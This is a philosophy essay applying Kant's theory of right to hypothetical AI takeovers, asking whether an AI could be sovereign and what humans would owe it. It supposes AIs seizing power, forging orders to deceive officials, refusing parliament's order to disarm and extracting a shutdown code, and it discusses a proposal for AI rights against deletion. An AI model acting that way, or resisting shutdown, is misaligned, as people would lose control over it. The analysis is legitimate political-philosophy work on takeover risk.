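Even if an AI is not a person, people may have to follow its instructions when humans with authority require them to. A traffic light has no authority, but Anna must stop when it is red because the council has passed a law requiring it. The council could also pass a law allowing each farmer to draw water from the stream up to the amount a machine calculates. The council would still be the lawgiver, even if no councillor could repeat the calculation. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, says that the law already treats software that concludes contracts in this way. An algorithm's mistake binds its user, as a slip of the pen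 binds the writer.

This works only while the law belongs to humans. If the whole council died and the machine went on allocating water, the old water law might survive, since laws usually outlive the people who pass them. But if the machine then issued rules about marriage and inheritance, and its drones punished anyone who broke them, those rules would have no lawgiver.

The people who built the machine could be responsible for what it did without being its lawgivers, just as someone who blows up a dam is responsible for the flood but does not govern the flooded land. Kant says that we may impute the bad results of a wrongful act to whoever committed it (6:228), so people who unlawfully released such a machine would be responsible for the harm it caused.

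Humans who governed through an AI might want to deny that they were in charge. Chesterman describes a similar danger in liability law. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the damage it caused, even though the car might own nothing. Officers who ruled through an AI could likewise blame the AI for their decrees. On Kant's theory, the decrees would still be the officers' own, and subjects would owe them whatever they owe any group that has seized power.

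### Can a machine hold an office?

Kant sometimes uses "person" more broadly, as when he calls the legislature, the executive and the judiciary "moral persons" (6:316). He means offices or bodies that can act and have rights but are not identical with any individual. The crown, for instance, survives the death of each king. A machine might therefore seem able to rule without being a person, by filling an office whose authority does not depend on who holds it. Louis XV became king of France in 1715 at the age of five, when nobody could seriously have treated him as the author of a law.

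But the five-year-old king did not make France's laws, because the Duke of Orléans governed as regent in his name. Since a sovereign has to be embodied in an actual person, if the holder of the office can't rule, somebody else must. If a machine were on the throne, the lawgiver would be whoever decided which of its outputs counted as laws and had them carried out. If nobody did this, the throne would in effect be vacant.

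A legislature could declare the machine a legal person. Chesterman notes that the law already recognises temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador as persons, and that human guardians protect some of these natural objects. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could give AI legal personality too, but that none is obliged to and, for now, none should. Corporations are a poor precedent, on this view, because they are made up of people, and we can trace their decisions to those people.

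Legal personality of this kind would not make an AI sovereign. Alexander and Simon explain in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that a state merely recognises natural persons, but creates corporate persons and can dissolve them. An AI that was a person only by statute would owe its status to the state, so that status could not show that it had authority over the state. It would also remain a thing in Kant's sense, because a legislature cannot make a being free by declaring it free.

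Chesterman also asks whether the human legal order would stay sovereign if superintelligent systems appeared, since licences, liability and sanctions all rely on the state's ability to compel obedience. That is a question about power. If a state could no longer compel an AI to obey, that alone would not give the AI any authority.

In Kant's ideal republic, the law itself is sovereign and no longer attached to a particular person (6:341). Someone who favoured rule by machine could find more support here, since a machine with no interests of its own might apply the law more evenly than any official. But Kant adds that every true republic is a representative system, in which the citizens protect their rights through deputies. The law is sovereign there because the people make it. Kant also thinks verdicts should come from fellow citizens whom the people have chosen for the purpose (6:317), so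 a machine could advise those citizens but not replace them.

### Can a non-human represent the people?

An AI that was a person could be the author of a law. But Kant's sovereign also has to represent the united will of a people, and an AI might not belong to the people it ruled.

Kant allows a sovereign to be a foreigner. In a note to *Perpetual Peace* (8:344), he says that the right to govern a state can pass by inheritance to someone who already rules another. George I, for example, already ruled Hanover and spoke little English when he became king of Britain in 1714. Kant holds that in such cases the state acquires a ruler without becoming the ruler's property.

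George was nevertheless a human being, and if he had become a private citizen, the laws on theft, marriage and inheritance would have applied to him as they did to everyone else. This matters because the united will consists in all deciding the same thing for each. An AI that made laws about food, childbirth and old age would be making rules for a life it could never lead. Still, a celibate king also makes marriage laws that he will never need, so the difference may be one of degree.

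The answer depends largely on how humans and AI persons would live together. *Artificial Persons* (2026) asks whether they would share one constitutional order or relate as two groups under something like the law of peoples, and whether a human could opt in to the constitution that governed artificial persons. It argues that if AI systems satisfied the grounds of political personhood, humans could not disregard this merely because recognition would complicate their theories or their lives. If the two groups lived under common laws, an AI citizen might be able to represent everyone, as a human citizen can, but an AI that ruled human beings would be a foreign conqueror if the two were separate peoples.

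A constitution that permanently reserved supreme power for AI systems would also fail the test of the original contract, for the same reason that a law making one class hereditary rulers would fail it. That failure would not entitle its subjects to disobey, but the AI would have a duty to reform the constitution.

### A master who needs no master

In the sixth thesis of the 1784 essay (8:23), Kant argues that a human being who lives among others needs a master, because he will exempt himself from the law whenever he can. The master can only come from the human race, so he needs a master too, and so does anyone set over him. Kant concludes that a complete solution is impossible, since nobody can build anything perfectly straight out of wood as crooked as human nature.

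Kant was probably describing the available candidates here, who in 1784 were all human, rather than laying down a rule that only humans may govern humans. In a note to the passage, he says that we do not know the nature of the inhabitants of other planets, and that perhaps each of them can fully attain his destiny within his own life. He was evidently not claiming that every rational being must have the faults humans have.

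On this reading, the argument might favour an AI. Kant's regress arises because every human ruler has selfish animal impulses and so needs a master too. An AI has no appetite and no children to enrich, so if it had no other selfish impulses, it might be a master who needed no master. But it could still be unjust, because it could pursue a goal acquired in training as ruthlessly as a tyrant pursues wealth.

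A perfectly just AI would overcome the difficulty Kant describes in 1784, but not the one he describes in the Doctrine of Right, where even sincere neighbours like Anna and Bruno need a court. An AI that judged every boundary correctly but had only the standing of a third neighbour would not be a court, though its incorruptibility would be an excellent reason to ask its advice.

The essay also gives a reason for human beings to govern themselves. According to its third thesis, nature wants them to produce everything beyond their animal existence by their own reason, and the fifth thesis applies this to a just constitution. A constitution imposed by an AI would not be their own achievement, unless we count the AI itself as one. But this is a claim about the purpose of human history, and Kant does not use it to derive a right to disobey anyone.

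### The good autocrat

Kant rejects as evasive the claim that monarchy is the best constitution if the monarch is good, meaning that he has both the judgement and the will to do right (6:339). He thinks it means only that the best constitution is the one that makes the head of state the best ruler, which is a tautology. A people choosing a constitution needs to know how to get good rulers and keep them good.

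Supporters of rule by a good AI have a reply that monarchists lacked, because developers can train and test an AI before giving it power, whereas a royal family can't design its heirs. If the developers' methods were reliable, rule by a good AI would be a definite proposal rather than a tautology. But its subjects would also want to know that the AI would stay good, so somebody would have to be able to test and correct it after it took office. In Kant's scheme, the sovereign is the one who may dismiss the ruler. If humans kept the right to correct or remove the AI, it would be at most a ruler under a human sovereign. Without that right, they would be relying on its character, as the subjects of a good king rely on his.

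Kant's other objection applies even if the autocrat's character is perfect. He grants that autocracy is the simplest way to administer the law. But if the whole people passively obeyed one person, he says, the state would have subjects who were not also citizens. Even the best imaginable AI would leave human beings as subjects and not citizens if it made all their laws. This is a strong argument against installing an AI autocrat, though not for disobeying one that already rules.

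### Minds that humans cannot follow

An AI's subjects might also be unable to understand its reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of governance assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. To test this, Rost imagines a superintelligent system that tries to carry out a limited mandate, which human institutions periodically renew and may revoke.

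Even so, the arrangement fails on four of Rost's six criteria for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. One is that the system's mandate would tend to grow, because it would outperform human institutions at almost everything. The other is that a government that relied on a single system would be in serious trouble if that system failed. Rost thinks the remaining two failures require new political theory. Citizens could not assess justifications they could not follow, and they could not effectively contest the decisions of an agent far more capable than they were.

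Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people cannot access, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people could not follow even with full access. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult a program that estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending, although the company that made it kept its method secret. Disclosure could have made that program's reasoning accessible, but it would not help with incomprehensible reasoning.

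A natural objection is that criteria taken from democratic theory were bound to reject a governor defined as more intelligent than everyone else. Rost replies that the same criteria give varied results for existing institutions; central banks, for example, largely meet the one for accountability. Rost adds that where the imagined system fails, the fault may lie in democratic theory, which has never had to state its assumption that rulers and ruled have comparable minds.

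Rost discusses delegated authority, not seized power, and does not draw on Kant. Kant's theory seems to need less parity than the theories Rost examines. In his view, subjects must obey a law even if they can't see how it passes the test of the original contract. They also may not overrule a human sovereign, so Kant would find it hard to object to an AI sovereign on the ground that its subjects could not overrule it.

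Kant needs subjects to be able to understand the laws themselves. He defines public Right as the laws that a lawgiver has to make public (6:311), and he thinks we can hold someone responsible for an offence only if they knew the law. If an AI wrote a tax code that no human accountant could follow, it could punish people for breaking the code, but it could not properly hold them responsible. An AI whose reasons were incomprehensible could avoid this problem by issuing rules that its subjects could read and apply.

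### The case for any rational being

Kant may have expected every sovereign to be human, but his theory may not require it. He thinks the moral law applies to all rational beings, and he tells subjects to obey the existing legislative power without asking them to check what kind of being holds it.

Kant's account of punishment (6:335) points to the same conclusion. When a citizen helps to make a penal law and then breaks it, Kant says, the lawgiver in him is pure reason (*homo noumenon*), while the criminal is the human being as he appears in experience. If reason makes the law, it is hard to see why the reasoner must have a human body. In *Perpetual Peace* (8:366), Kant even says that a nation of devils could solve the problem of establishing a state if they were intelligent. He means that a state needs well-designed institutions more than good people, but he evidently saw nothing absurd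 in a state without human members.

These passages count strongly against excluding an AI just because it is not human, but they don't show that every AI person with enough power would be a sovereign. The devils live under laws that restrain all of them, and the citizen in the account of punishment is subject to the law that his own reason makes. Neither case involves one kind of rational being making laws for another kind when it could never live under those laws itself.

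The best extension of Kant's theory is probably that an AI person could be sovereign over human beings if it ruled through general laws and could live under common laws with them. Kant does not state the second condition, and a strict reader could drop it, because Kant lets an autocrat stand above the law while he reigns and still requires his subjects to obey him.

Anna might be unable to tell whether an AI ruling the valley met even the basic condition of being a person. She can't prove that Bruno is free either, but she knows that the moral law binds her, and she has no reason to think that he is made differently. This reasoning helps her much less with an AI, which is made very differently. She may rebel against her sovereign if she wrongly takes the AI for a thing, or spend her life obeying laws that no person made if she wrongly takes it for a person.

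## What would humans owe under different kinds of AI rule?

Suppose an AI has taken over the country where Anna and Bruno live. On Kant's principles, their duty to obey it depends on whether it has set up a state, whether it can be that state's sovereign, and what it orders them to do. If the AI is a thing, it can't put anyone under an obligation, so the harder question is what people would owe it if it were a person.

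### An AI that kills or enslaves

An AI that sets out to exterminate people is not governing them, and nobody owes it obedience. An AI that enslaves people treats them as property, so it hasn't set up a state on any account of the state that requires a minimum of law. It looks a little more like a government, since it has to feed its workers and stop them from fighting, but the people it enslaves may still refuse all its orders and fight back.

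Even a strict reader of Kant can accept that workers enslaved by an AI owe it no obedience, because Kant's ban on resistance applies to subjects, and these workers are not subjects. In the 1793 essay, Kant says that neither a contract nor military force can make a person cease to be his own master (8:293). Nobody can become like a domestic animal, which its owner uses as he likes, even if the owner may not maim or kill him. The same passage covers an AI that keeps human beings as pets. They would owe it no more than slaves in a mine would, though they might have good food and excellent medical care.

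The AI might claim that humans deserve slavery as a punishment for their wars. Kant allows a court to reduce a criminal to something close to slavery (6:329–330), but only for the criminal's own offence, and the condition does not pass to his children. The AI therefore could not enslave Anna for wars that earlier generations fought.

Kant's unpublished note on rebellion lists cases in which a people may rebel, including assassination, forced religion and "compulsion to unnatural sins". The list ends with "etc., etc.", which Beck points out is Kant's own wording. Mass killing by the ruler surely belongs on such a list.

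### An AI that rules by unpredictable commands

An AI might keep people safe without giving them any laws. On Monday it orders Anna to move her sheep, on Tuesday it gives her barn to Bruno, and on Thursday it returns the barn to her. Its drones stop every theft and fight. Each order may be wise, because the AI works out afresh every morning how to prevent violence, but nobody knows in advance what it will require.

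Kant distinguishes laws from decrees, which the executive issues to decide particular cases (6:316). This AI has executive power of a sort, but it issues only decrees, so it is not a legislative power that people could have a duty to obey. Even if its streets are safe, this regime fits Grgić's description of barbarism as a monopoly of force that leaves a territory without a state of right.

The AI could reply that it does have one public law that applies to everyone, which is to do whatever the AI says. Kant's account of labour contracts suggests an answer. Kant says that a servant who agrees to do any amount of work his master wants has given himself away as property, because the master may work him to death, as planters did to slaves in the Sugar Islands. A person can contract only for work of a definite kind and amount. A law that required obedience to any future command would likewise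 leave Anna with nothing of her own for a court to protect.

The better view is that Anna may ignore this AI's orders unless they require something she owes Bruno anyway. For example, she has no complaint if a drone stops her from hitting him. A strict reader may still want her to obey, since Kant tells the people to endure even abuses they consider unbearable. But he says this about abuse of the supreme legislative power, which this AI does not exercise.

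The boundary between orders and law is not sharp. If the AI's decisions became regular enough for people to plan around, and it settled disputes by the same pattern, its orders would gradually become customary law. People could then have a duty to obey them even if the AI had never announced a constitution.

### An AI that governs for human welfare

Now suppose the AI publishes general laws, and its courts apply them equally to everyone. A court awards Anna the strip of land that she and Bruno quarrelled over and explains its decision to Bruno. Nobody is hungry, and most people live to be a hundred. But there is no parliament, and no human has any say in the laws.

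This regime meets the usual conditions for being a state. If the AI is a person and could live under common laws with humans, it can probably be their sovereign too. Anna must then pay its taxes, give truthful evidence in its courts and stay out of plots against it, even though it took power by force. There are no massacres or lawlessness, so she can't cite them as grounds for disobeying.

Whether this is what Kant calls paternal government depends on what the laws are for. If the AI forbids Anna to dump waste in the stream because Bruno drinks from it, it is protecting Bruno. If it forbids her to drink wine because she would live longer without it, or chooses her career because it predicts that she will enjoy it, it is treating her like a child. Kant objects to making people happy against their will, but not to every law that promotes welfare. He lets the state tax property owners to support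 people who cannot support themselves (6:326) and restrict imports to keep the country strong enough to defend itself (8:298–299).

Kant calls paternal government the greatest despotism conceivable because its subjects depend on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness for wanting them to be happy at all (8:290–291). Since freedom in Kant's sense is independence from another's choice, a kind ruler who claims authority over Anna's whole life can take away more of her freedom than a greedy one who takes a third of her wool and doesn't care how she lives. Kant contrasts paternal government with "patriotic" government, which also treats its subjects as members of a family, but under laws that recognise their independence (6:316–317).

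The AI could not answer this by showing that people were happy. Kant grants Rousseau's point that people might be happier in a state of nature, or even under a despot (6:318). He thinks the welfare of a state consists in how well its constitution agrees with principles of Right. People's approval would not settle the matter either. Kant observes that people become content with any constitution that lasts long enough, because they come to judge both their happiness and their rights by the peace they are used to (8:305–306).

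Kant still doesn't release the subjects of a paternal government from obedience, because his ban on resistance depends on who has the authority to judge, not on how good the government is. In his view, despots and rebels often make the same mistake. The sovereign becomes a despot because he wants to make the people happy in his way, and the people rebel because they want to be happy in their own (8:302). If Anna overthrew the AI for Bruno's good when Bruno liked living under it, she would be deciding for him how he ought to live. Maliks cites Korsgaard's similar remark that resistance from benevolent motives is itself paternalism. Anna's complaint would be better if it were that the AI denies her freedom, but by using force she would still make Bruno live by her judgement.

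Kant says, however, that a paternal government suspends all its subjects' freedom and that they then "have no rights whatsoever". He probably means that they have no rights that limit what the ruler may decide for them. If he meant it literally, a paternal government would not treat anyone as having rights, so it would not be a state, and nobody would have to obey it. But his ban on resistance makes no exception for paternal rulers. Anna can still sue Bruno under such a government, and the court will protect her land against him, so it is a legal order. It is a very bad one, because she has no assurance that the AI will leave any part of her life for her to run.

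Kant's published works reject resistance to a tyranny that denies autonomy to the citizens' legislation. Beck says Kant's theory of natural law makes it easy to suppose he could have defended such resistance, which is a reasonable supposition.

If the AI let people pursue happiness in their own way, Kant might find something to admire in its rule. In *Perpetual Peace*, he says that how a state is governed matters far more to the people than who holds sovereign power (8:352–353). An autocrat can govern in the spirit of a representative system, as Frederick II of Prussia claimed to do when he called himself the first servant of the state. But governing this way means separating making laws from carrying them out, so an AI that did both would be a despot even if its laws were excellent. Having one copy of the AI write the laws and another enforce them might not help if the copies always agreed.

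Kant also expects autocracies to reform themselves gradually into republics, and an AI that meant to rule forever would neglect that duty. He argues that a people could not make its religious doctrines permanent, because this would stop its descendants from correcting mistakes, and that a legislator may not impose on a people what the people could not impose on itself (8:304–305). Permanently excluding humans from lawmaking seems at least as objectionable. But Kant would have people oppose such a law through public criticism rather than force.

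The AI might say that humans are too unruly to govern themselves. Kant discusses a similar argument, that people are unworthy of the rights they claim and need a supreme power to keep them under control. He calls this a counsel of desperation and warns that if nobody appeals to right but only to force, the people may resort to force too (8:306). He means this as a warning to rulers and does not thereby permit rebellion. Still, only a lawgiver can be sovereign, and an AI that justified its rule only in this way would be claiming to control humans rather than to give them law.

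Kantians would disagree about what Anna owes this regime. On a strict reading, she must obey. She probably must also obey on Maliks and Ripstein's view that only very tyrannical regimes fail to be states. Someone who thinks only a republic is a state would say that she may resist. Varden would probably say that she has prudential reasons to obey but no moral obligation. On Westphal's account, it matters whether living in the state helps people improve their characters. An AI that made every difficult choice for them might leave them few opportunities to do so.

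If the AI is a thing, nobody is making the laws, however fair the rules are. Anna and Bruno would still have to respect each other's provisional rights, and they would have a duty to set up a state of their own. Their new legislature could immediately enact the machine's whole code. The rules would be the same, but Anna would then have to follow them as laws made by human beings who could change them.

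### An AI that restores human lawmaking

An AI might seize power, perhaps to stop a nuclear war, and then recall parliament. Parliament makes the laws and human judges apply them, while the AI keeps the weapons and promises to protect the constitution. There is clearly a state, and Anna must obey parliament's laws, but it is less clear whether parliament or the AI is sovereign.

Kant's objection to a body appointed to resist the sovereign applies here too. If the AI may suspend parliament whenever it judges the constitution to be in danger, then the AI is the real sovereign and parliament legislates with the AI's permission. Kant thought that letting people imagine their deputies limited the sovereign could not hide the despotism (6:319–320).

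This argument cannot rest on power alone, because many armies could overthrow their parliaments and their generals are still not sovereign. The AI's status depends on whether it claims a right to overrule parliament. If it would disarm on parliament's order, it is an official, even though it controls very dangerous weapons. If it would refuse, it has kept some of the power it took. Parliament might be unable to find out which is true without giving the order.

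The AI might also find it hard to keep only part of the supreme power. Kant's argument about Louis XVI implies that if the AI made parliament responsible for the public debt, all legislative power would pass to the people's deputies, whether or not the AI intended this. The AI would then have no right to use the veto it had reserved for itself, though it might still have the force to do so.

Kant allows a state to delay restoring another state's freedom if haste would do harm, but not to delay it forever (8:347). The AI that recalls parliament roughly follows this rule, provided it really gives up control. An AI that governs for human welfare and promises to restore self-government "when people are ready" would have to set a standard of readiness that people could meet.

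Under this arrangement, it matters less to Anna whether the AI is a person. If it is a thing, it cannot rival parliament for sovereignty, though parliament may still be unable to control it. Either way, she owes obedience to the laws parliament makes.

### A few humans who rule through AI

Five officers who seize power with AI systems that follow their orders are ordinary revolutionaries, and people must obey them if they set up a state. Someone who thinks an AI can only be a thing therefore has to accept the awkward result that she might owe obedience to five dictators who used AI to enforce harsh laws, but not to an AI that enforced much better ones.

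Whether the officers have founded a state depends partly on whether each of them lives under its laws. Kant says that in Venice only the full council stood above the law, while each noble, even the Doge, was a subject whom others could force to obey it (8:294). If the officers rule together as a council, and Anna can sue any one of them for an unpaid debt, their regime resembles Venice. If each officer has his own drones and no court can enforce the law against him, the five are separate powers with no common law.

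What the officers own also matters. Kant thinks a sovereign should own no land privately, because he could then take it all and turn his subjects into serfs, and because no independent judge could settle disputes about his property (6:323–324). Officers who owned all the farms and all the machines that worked them could reduce people to serfdom without passing a law. If the officers could cut off anyone's food and no court would hear the complaint, people would have no legal standing against them. Great wealth alone, however, would not show that the regime was barbaric.

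No people could agree to a law that let the officers' children inherit power, for the reasons Kant gives against a hereditary ruling class. He thinks the state should let hereditary ranks die out as positions fall vacant (6:329). The officers' subjects could demand this but not enforce it.

The AI systems might also turn out to be persons. The officers would then be slaveholders, and on the view that a slave society is not a state, they would have no claim to human obedience either.

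The table shows whether people would owe obedience under each kind of rule. Except in the last column, it assumes that a ruling AI is a person.

| Kind of rule | Strict reading | A state must meet minimum conditions | Only a republic is a state | If the AI is a thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills or enslaves | No | No | No | No |
| AI gives unpredictable commands | Arguably | No | No | No |
| AI makes stable laws for human welfare | Yes | Yes | No | No |
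| AI restores human lawmaking | Yes | Yes | Yes, if parliament is sovereign | Yes, to parliament |
| A few humans rule through AI | Yes, if they make laws | Yes, if they meet the conditions | No | Same as for any human rulers |

### The people as dethroned sovereign

People who lived in a republic before the takeover have a better argument for resisting a well-behaved AI than any complaint about its laws. One can build it from two passages that Kant does not connect:

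1. In a republic, the united people are themselves sovereign.
2. An AI that seizes power over a republic dethrones them.
3. A sovereign dethroned by an unjust rebellion keeps his rights and may try to regain power.
4. So the people keep their rights and may try to regain power.

The first premise is Kant's claim that a people governing itself through deputies is the sovereign and does not merely represent it (6:341). The third premise comes from his remark that the rights of an exiled monarch "remain". This premise has to cover unjust conquests as well as rebellions, since an AI takeover may be a conquest, but Kant's reason for it does not seem to depend on the difference. The argument is even more plausible for a people than for a king, who only represented them.

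The argument doesn't help people who were living under a dictator when the AI took over. They were not sovereign, so it would preserve only the dictator's claim.

One objection is that the people may no longer exist as a united will. Unlike a king, who remains the same man in exile, a people is united only by its laws and institutions. If the AI has dissolved parliament, rebels who claim to be the dethroned sovereign may be just one of the factions that Kant thinks remain when a constitution falls.

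Other theories have an easier answer. Achenwall thought that one contract creates a society and another sets up its government, so on his view the society survives when the government falls. According to Maliks, some of Kant's republican followers thought that when tyranny dissolves the state, an enlightened people can act together outside any legal structure and write a new constitution. They would then answer to what Erhard called the court of conscience. Kant can give neither answer, because he rejects Achenwall's historical contracts and doesn't believe that a people can act together without law.

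A Kantian can reply instead that some of the republic's institutions may survive. On Maliks's interpretation, Kant objected to the leaders of the 1792 rising because they had opposed the National Assembly, and he held that the people could act only through institutions lawfully established for that purpose. A parliament that escaped abroad would be such an institution, but its claim to speak for the people would weaken over time as its members died and it could not hold elections at home.

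Even if no institution survives, it would be strange if the AI could end the people's right simply by unjustly dispersing their deputies, since an unjust rebellion does not end a king's right. But a right can exist when nobody can exercise it, as when a baby inherits a farm. So Anna may be correct that the people are the rightful sovereign, even if she is not entitled to act for them.

A further difficulty is that the former sovereign's members are now the AI's subjects. For Kant, a deposed king who goes into exile keeps his claim, but one who stays becomes a subject and must obey. Most people would stay. Before the takeover, Anna belonged to the sovereign people, but she was also a subject and never had a right to use force on their behalf by herself.

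Anna might answer that the king who stays has chosen to, since Kant describes him as preferring his own quiet and the peace of the state to the uncertainty of exile (6:323). If the AI governs the entire planet, she has no such choice, so her staying does not show that she has given anything up. This is a good reply to anyone who treats her presence as consent. But Kant never bases the duty to obey on consent, and Anna must still live under law with neighbours she cannot avoid.

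So the argument gives a surviving parliament abroad a fairly strong claim to restoration, but it does not give Anna a right to take up arms at home. The parliament would also struggle to act on its claim if it needed help from people in the country, because they owe the new regime honest obedience. The argument does strengthen Anna's public criticism of the AI, because she can say that it should return power to the people since that power is theirs, whether or not they would use it well.

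### What subjects may still do

Even where the AI is sovereign, Kant's exception for "inner morality" still applies, so Anna must refuse to give false evidence against Bruno. The exception doesn't cover a ban on wine, since she does nothing wrong by not drinking. An order never to study anything is harder to judge. Kant thinks people have an ethical duty to develop their abilities, so she might have to disobey, but he doesn't say whether the exception covers duties to oneself.

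She may also criticise the AI's laws in public. Kant defends this freedom partly because rulers make mistakes, and he says that supposing otherwise treats the head of state as divinely inspired and more than human (8:304). An AI that predicted the effects of its laws better than any human could might therefore claim not to need her complaints. But Kant has another reason that doesn't depend on the ruler's ignorance. He says that in matters of universal human duty, each person needs to be convinced by reason that the coercion is lawful (8:305). Even an AI that made very few mistakes would therefore have to explain its laws and let people discuss the explanation.

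Wit (1999), in *Kant and the Limits of Civil Obedience*, goes further, arguing that respect for the law requires us to speak out for reform. On that view, Anna would fail in a duty if she obeyed the welfare AI cheerfully and never mentioned that it had taken away her vote. She would have to campaign openly, though. Kant lets the state require secret societies to disclose their constitutions (6:325), and he thinks such societies would disappear if people were free to speak.

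The philosopher Philip Pettit complains that Kant has no concept of "contestatory citizenship", meaning citizenship that includes the power to challenge the government. Maliks replies that Kant provides for such challenges in public debate and in the legislative assembly. Under an AI that had abolished parliament, only public debate would be left.

Anna can also petition the AI for particular reforms. If it rations water but exempts its own data centres for no good reason, she can object that a whole people could never agree to such an unequal burden. She can also ask it to let human beings vote, first on the budget and then on other laws. Since Kant thinks passive citizens must be able to become active ones, she would be asking for something the AI owes her.

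Finally, Anna may leave. Kant says that a subject has a right to emigrate, because the state cannot keep him as if he were its property (6:338). He may take his movable goods and the money from selling his land. An AI that ruled only one country would have to let Anna sell the farm and go. If it ruled the whole planet, she could still have this right but be unable to use it. Kant doesn't say that a ruler must leave people somewhere to go. But if subjects are not the state's property, an AI with that much power has a good reason to leave some territory under human government.

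## How much protection does Kant's theory of right give against an AI takeover?

Kant's theory protects people fairly well before an AI takeover and less well during one. After a successful takeover, it mostly protects the new ruler.

### Before, during and after

Kant's theory forbids anyone who can have duties from attempting a takeover. If an AI were a person, his ban on revolution would bind it if it was a subject of the state, and his limits on conquest would bind it if it was not. An AI that is a thing has no duties, so only the people who build and run it can break these rules.

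People may act against an AI before it attacks. A legislature may license or ban dangerous machines, and if the AI is a thing, destroying it wrongs at most its owner. If the AI is a person outside any state, Kant's account of the state of nature applies. He says that nobody has to learn from bitter experience that another person means harm, and that people may use force against someone who by his nature already threatens them (6:307). They could demand that the AI accept common laws and let them inspect it, and the AI could demand similar assurances from them.

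Under Kant's theory, once a takeover has begun, the lawful state may suppress it and nobody may join it. Kant calls an attempt to overthrow the sovereign high treason and thinks it deserves death (6:320). If the AI needs people to move money, open doors or keep power stations running, and enough of them refuse, the takeover will fail. But obedient subjects are also easy to deceive. A clerk who receives an order that the AI has forged in the minister's name might carry it out because he thinks he is obeying the state.

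If the old state falls before the AI has set up a new one, people are back in the state of nature and may still fight the AI until it founds a state. Suppose a colonel knows a code that shuts down the data centres the AI runs on. In May, while parliament is sitting, she has a duty to use it. By July parliament is gone, the AI has published a constitution, and its courts are hearing cases. If the AI can be a sovereign, using the code is now high treason.

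The old government could have prepared for this by building a switch that shuts the data centres down unless officials reset it every week. No subject would be rebelling when the switch triggered, because the lawful state had set it. But the AI could order anyone who knew about the switch to reveal it, and Kant's requirement of honest obedience would seem to oblige the colonel to answer. People who accept Kant's theory therefore have to take most of their precautions before a takeover.

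### Does Kant reward usurpers who win quickly?

On Kant's account, any usurper is a criminal, but everyone may fight one who has only partly succeeded and must obey one who has succeeded completely. This seems to reward thoroughness. A parliament that escapes abroad may keep its claim to rule, so the usurper has a reason to make sure nobody escapes.

Few human usurpers win so completely, but an AI might. It could also predict that people who shared Kant's view would think they had to obey it once it had won.

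Kant's publicity test does not solve this problem. Under the test, rebellion is wrong because rebels have to keep their plans secret. But Kant warns that a plan is not right merely because someone can announce it, since whoever has decisively superior power has no need to hide his plans (8:384–385). A strong enough AI could announce its takeover in advance, so the test would not rule the takeover out.

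Kant can reply that winning does not justify the usurper's seizure of power, and that Anna accepts the AI's court only because she and Bruno need one. But the AI still gets the obedience it wanted, and it may not care that it had no right to take power.

A better reply is that right is not a system of incentives. If Anna ignored the court to discourage future usurpers, she would sacrifice Bruno's security to deter somebody else. Other sound rules also help wrongdoers. The rule that protects honest buyers at a public market makes stolen horses easier to sell, but that alone is not a reason to abolish it.

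This reply defends the duty, but Kant can't treat incentives as irrelevant to right. He says that legal duties, unlike ethical ones, allow incentives other than duty itself (6:219), and punishment provides one. He also considers whether a threat could work when he discusses a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another man off a plank (6:235–236). Kant thinks the survivor does wrong but that no criminal law can apply to him, because the threat of a later execution cannot outweigh the certainty of drowning now.

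The threat of punishment would not deter an AI that was sure of winning. The prospect of ruling people who refused to cooperate might deter it, but Kant's doctrine removes that prospect. Parliament could pass a law forbidding anyone to obey an AI usurper, but the AI could repeal it as soon as it became sovereign.

How much this matters depends on how much the AI needs human help. If its machines can do everything, it has little reason to care whether people cooperate. But if it will need engineers and miners for thirty years, a population that would never work for it is a serious deterrent to a takeover. In that case, the objection is right that Kant's theory makes people less safe, even if Kant is also right about their duty to obey.

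### A people of devils

Kant expects law to work even among people who have no respect for it. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795, 8:366), he explains how his nation of intelligent devils could organise a state. Each devil needs general laws to survive, but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. The solution is a constitution that sets their selfish inclinations against one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. For example, a devil who would like to steal still helps to catch other thieves, to protect his own property.

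Kant's solution for a nation of devils works only if each devil needs the law's protection and the others together can restrain him. An AI stronger than everyone else combined meets neither condition, because it can protect itself without laws and the others cannot make it obey them. Kant says that setting up such a state is a matter of good organisation, which people can achieve, but organising the weaker devils would not help if all of them together were too weak to restrain the strongest.

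Johann Benjamin Erhard, the republican doctor, imagined a different devil in the same year. Clarke (2018), in *Introduction to J. B. Erhard’s ‘Devil’s Apology’ (1795)*, writes that this devil wants to be the only free being and to subjugate all the others. Two beings who acted on this principle would come into conflict, so only one devil can succeed. Erhard adds that even wicked people have an interest in denying that the devil exists, because he would ruin their plans. Clarke also notes that Kant seems to have borrowed this figure for his discussion of the execution of kings. Erhard's devil resembles a despot, while Kant's is a rebel who makes it his rule to break the law. An AI that seized power and then enslaved everyone would fit both descriptions.

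*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes similar difficulties with punishing AI agents. Companies may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, and people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. Even if they could, the threat of being disabled might not deter it, because its motives may be very different from ours. The paper therefore considers designing AI agents to take an "internal point of view" toward law, treating it as a reason to act and not just as a warning about penalties. Such an agent would obey even if nobody could punish it. Kant's theory of right does not require this attitude, because it concerns only outward conduct. If nobody can enforce the law against an AI, people have to hope that it acts from a motive that Kant assigns to ethics.

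Perhaps there would be many AIs, none strong enough to defeat all the others. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a social contract that would give AI systems the right not to be deleted and to own their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computers they need. Sekatskaya argues that AIs would keep the contract partly because they would want protection from one another. If one tried to seize power, the others would join humans in stopping it, and could act as fast as it did. AIs would also depend on people for electricity, microchips and legal institutions.

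This is close to Kant's solution and has the same weakness. A balance of power protects only those with enough power to affect it. Several AIs might keep the peace among themselves by dividing up the world and its human inhabitants, as European monarchs divided Poland in Kant's lifetime. Sekatskaya concedes that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical work, but argues that a war with humans would still be an unnecessary risk. That gives the AI a reason to be cautious, but the reason gets weaker as the AI needs people less.

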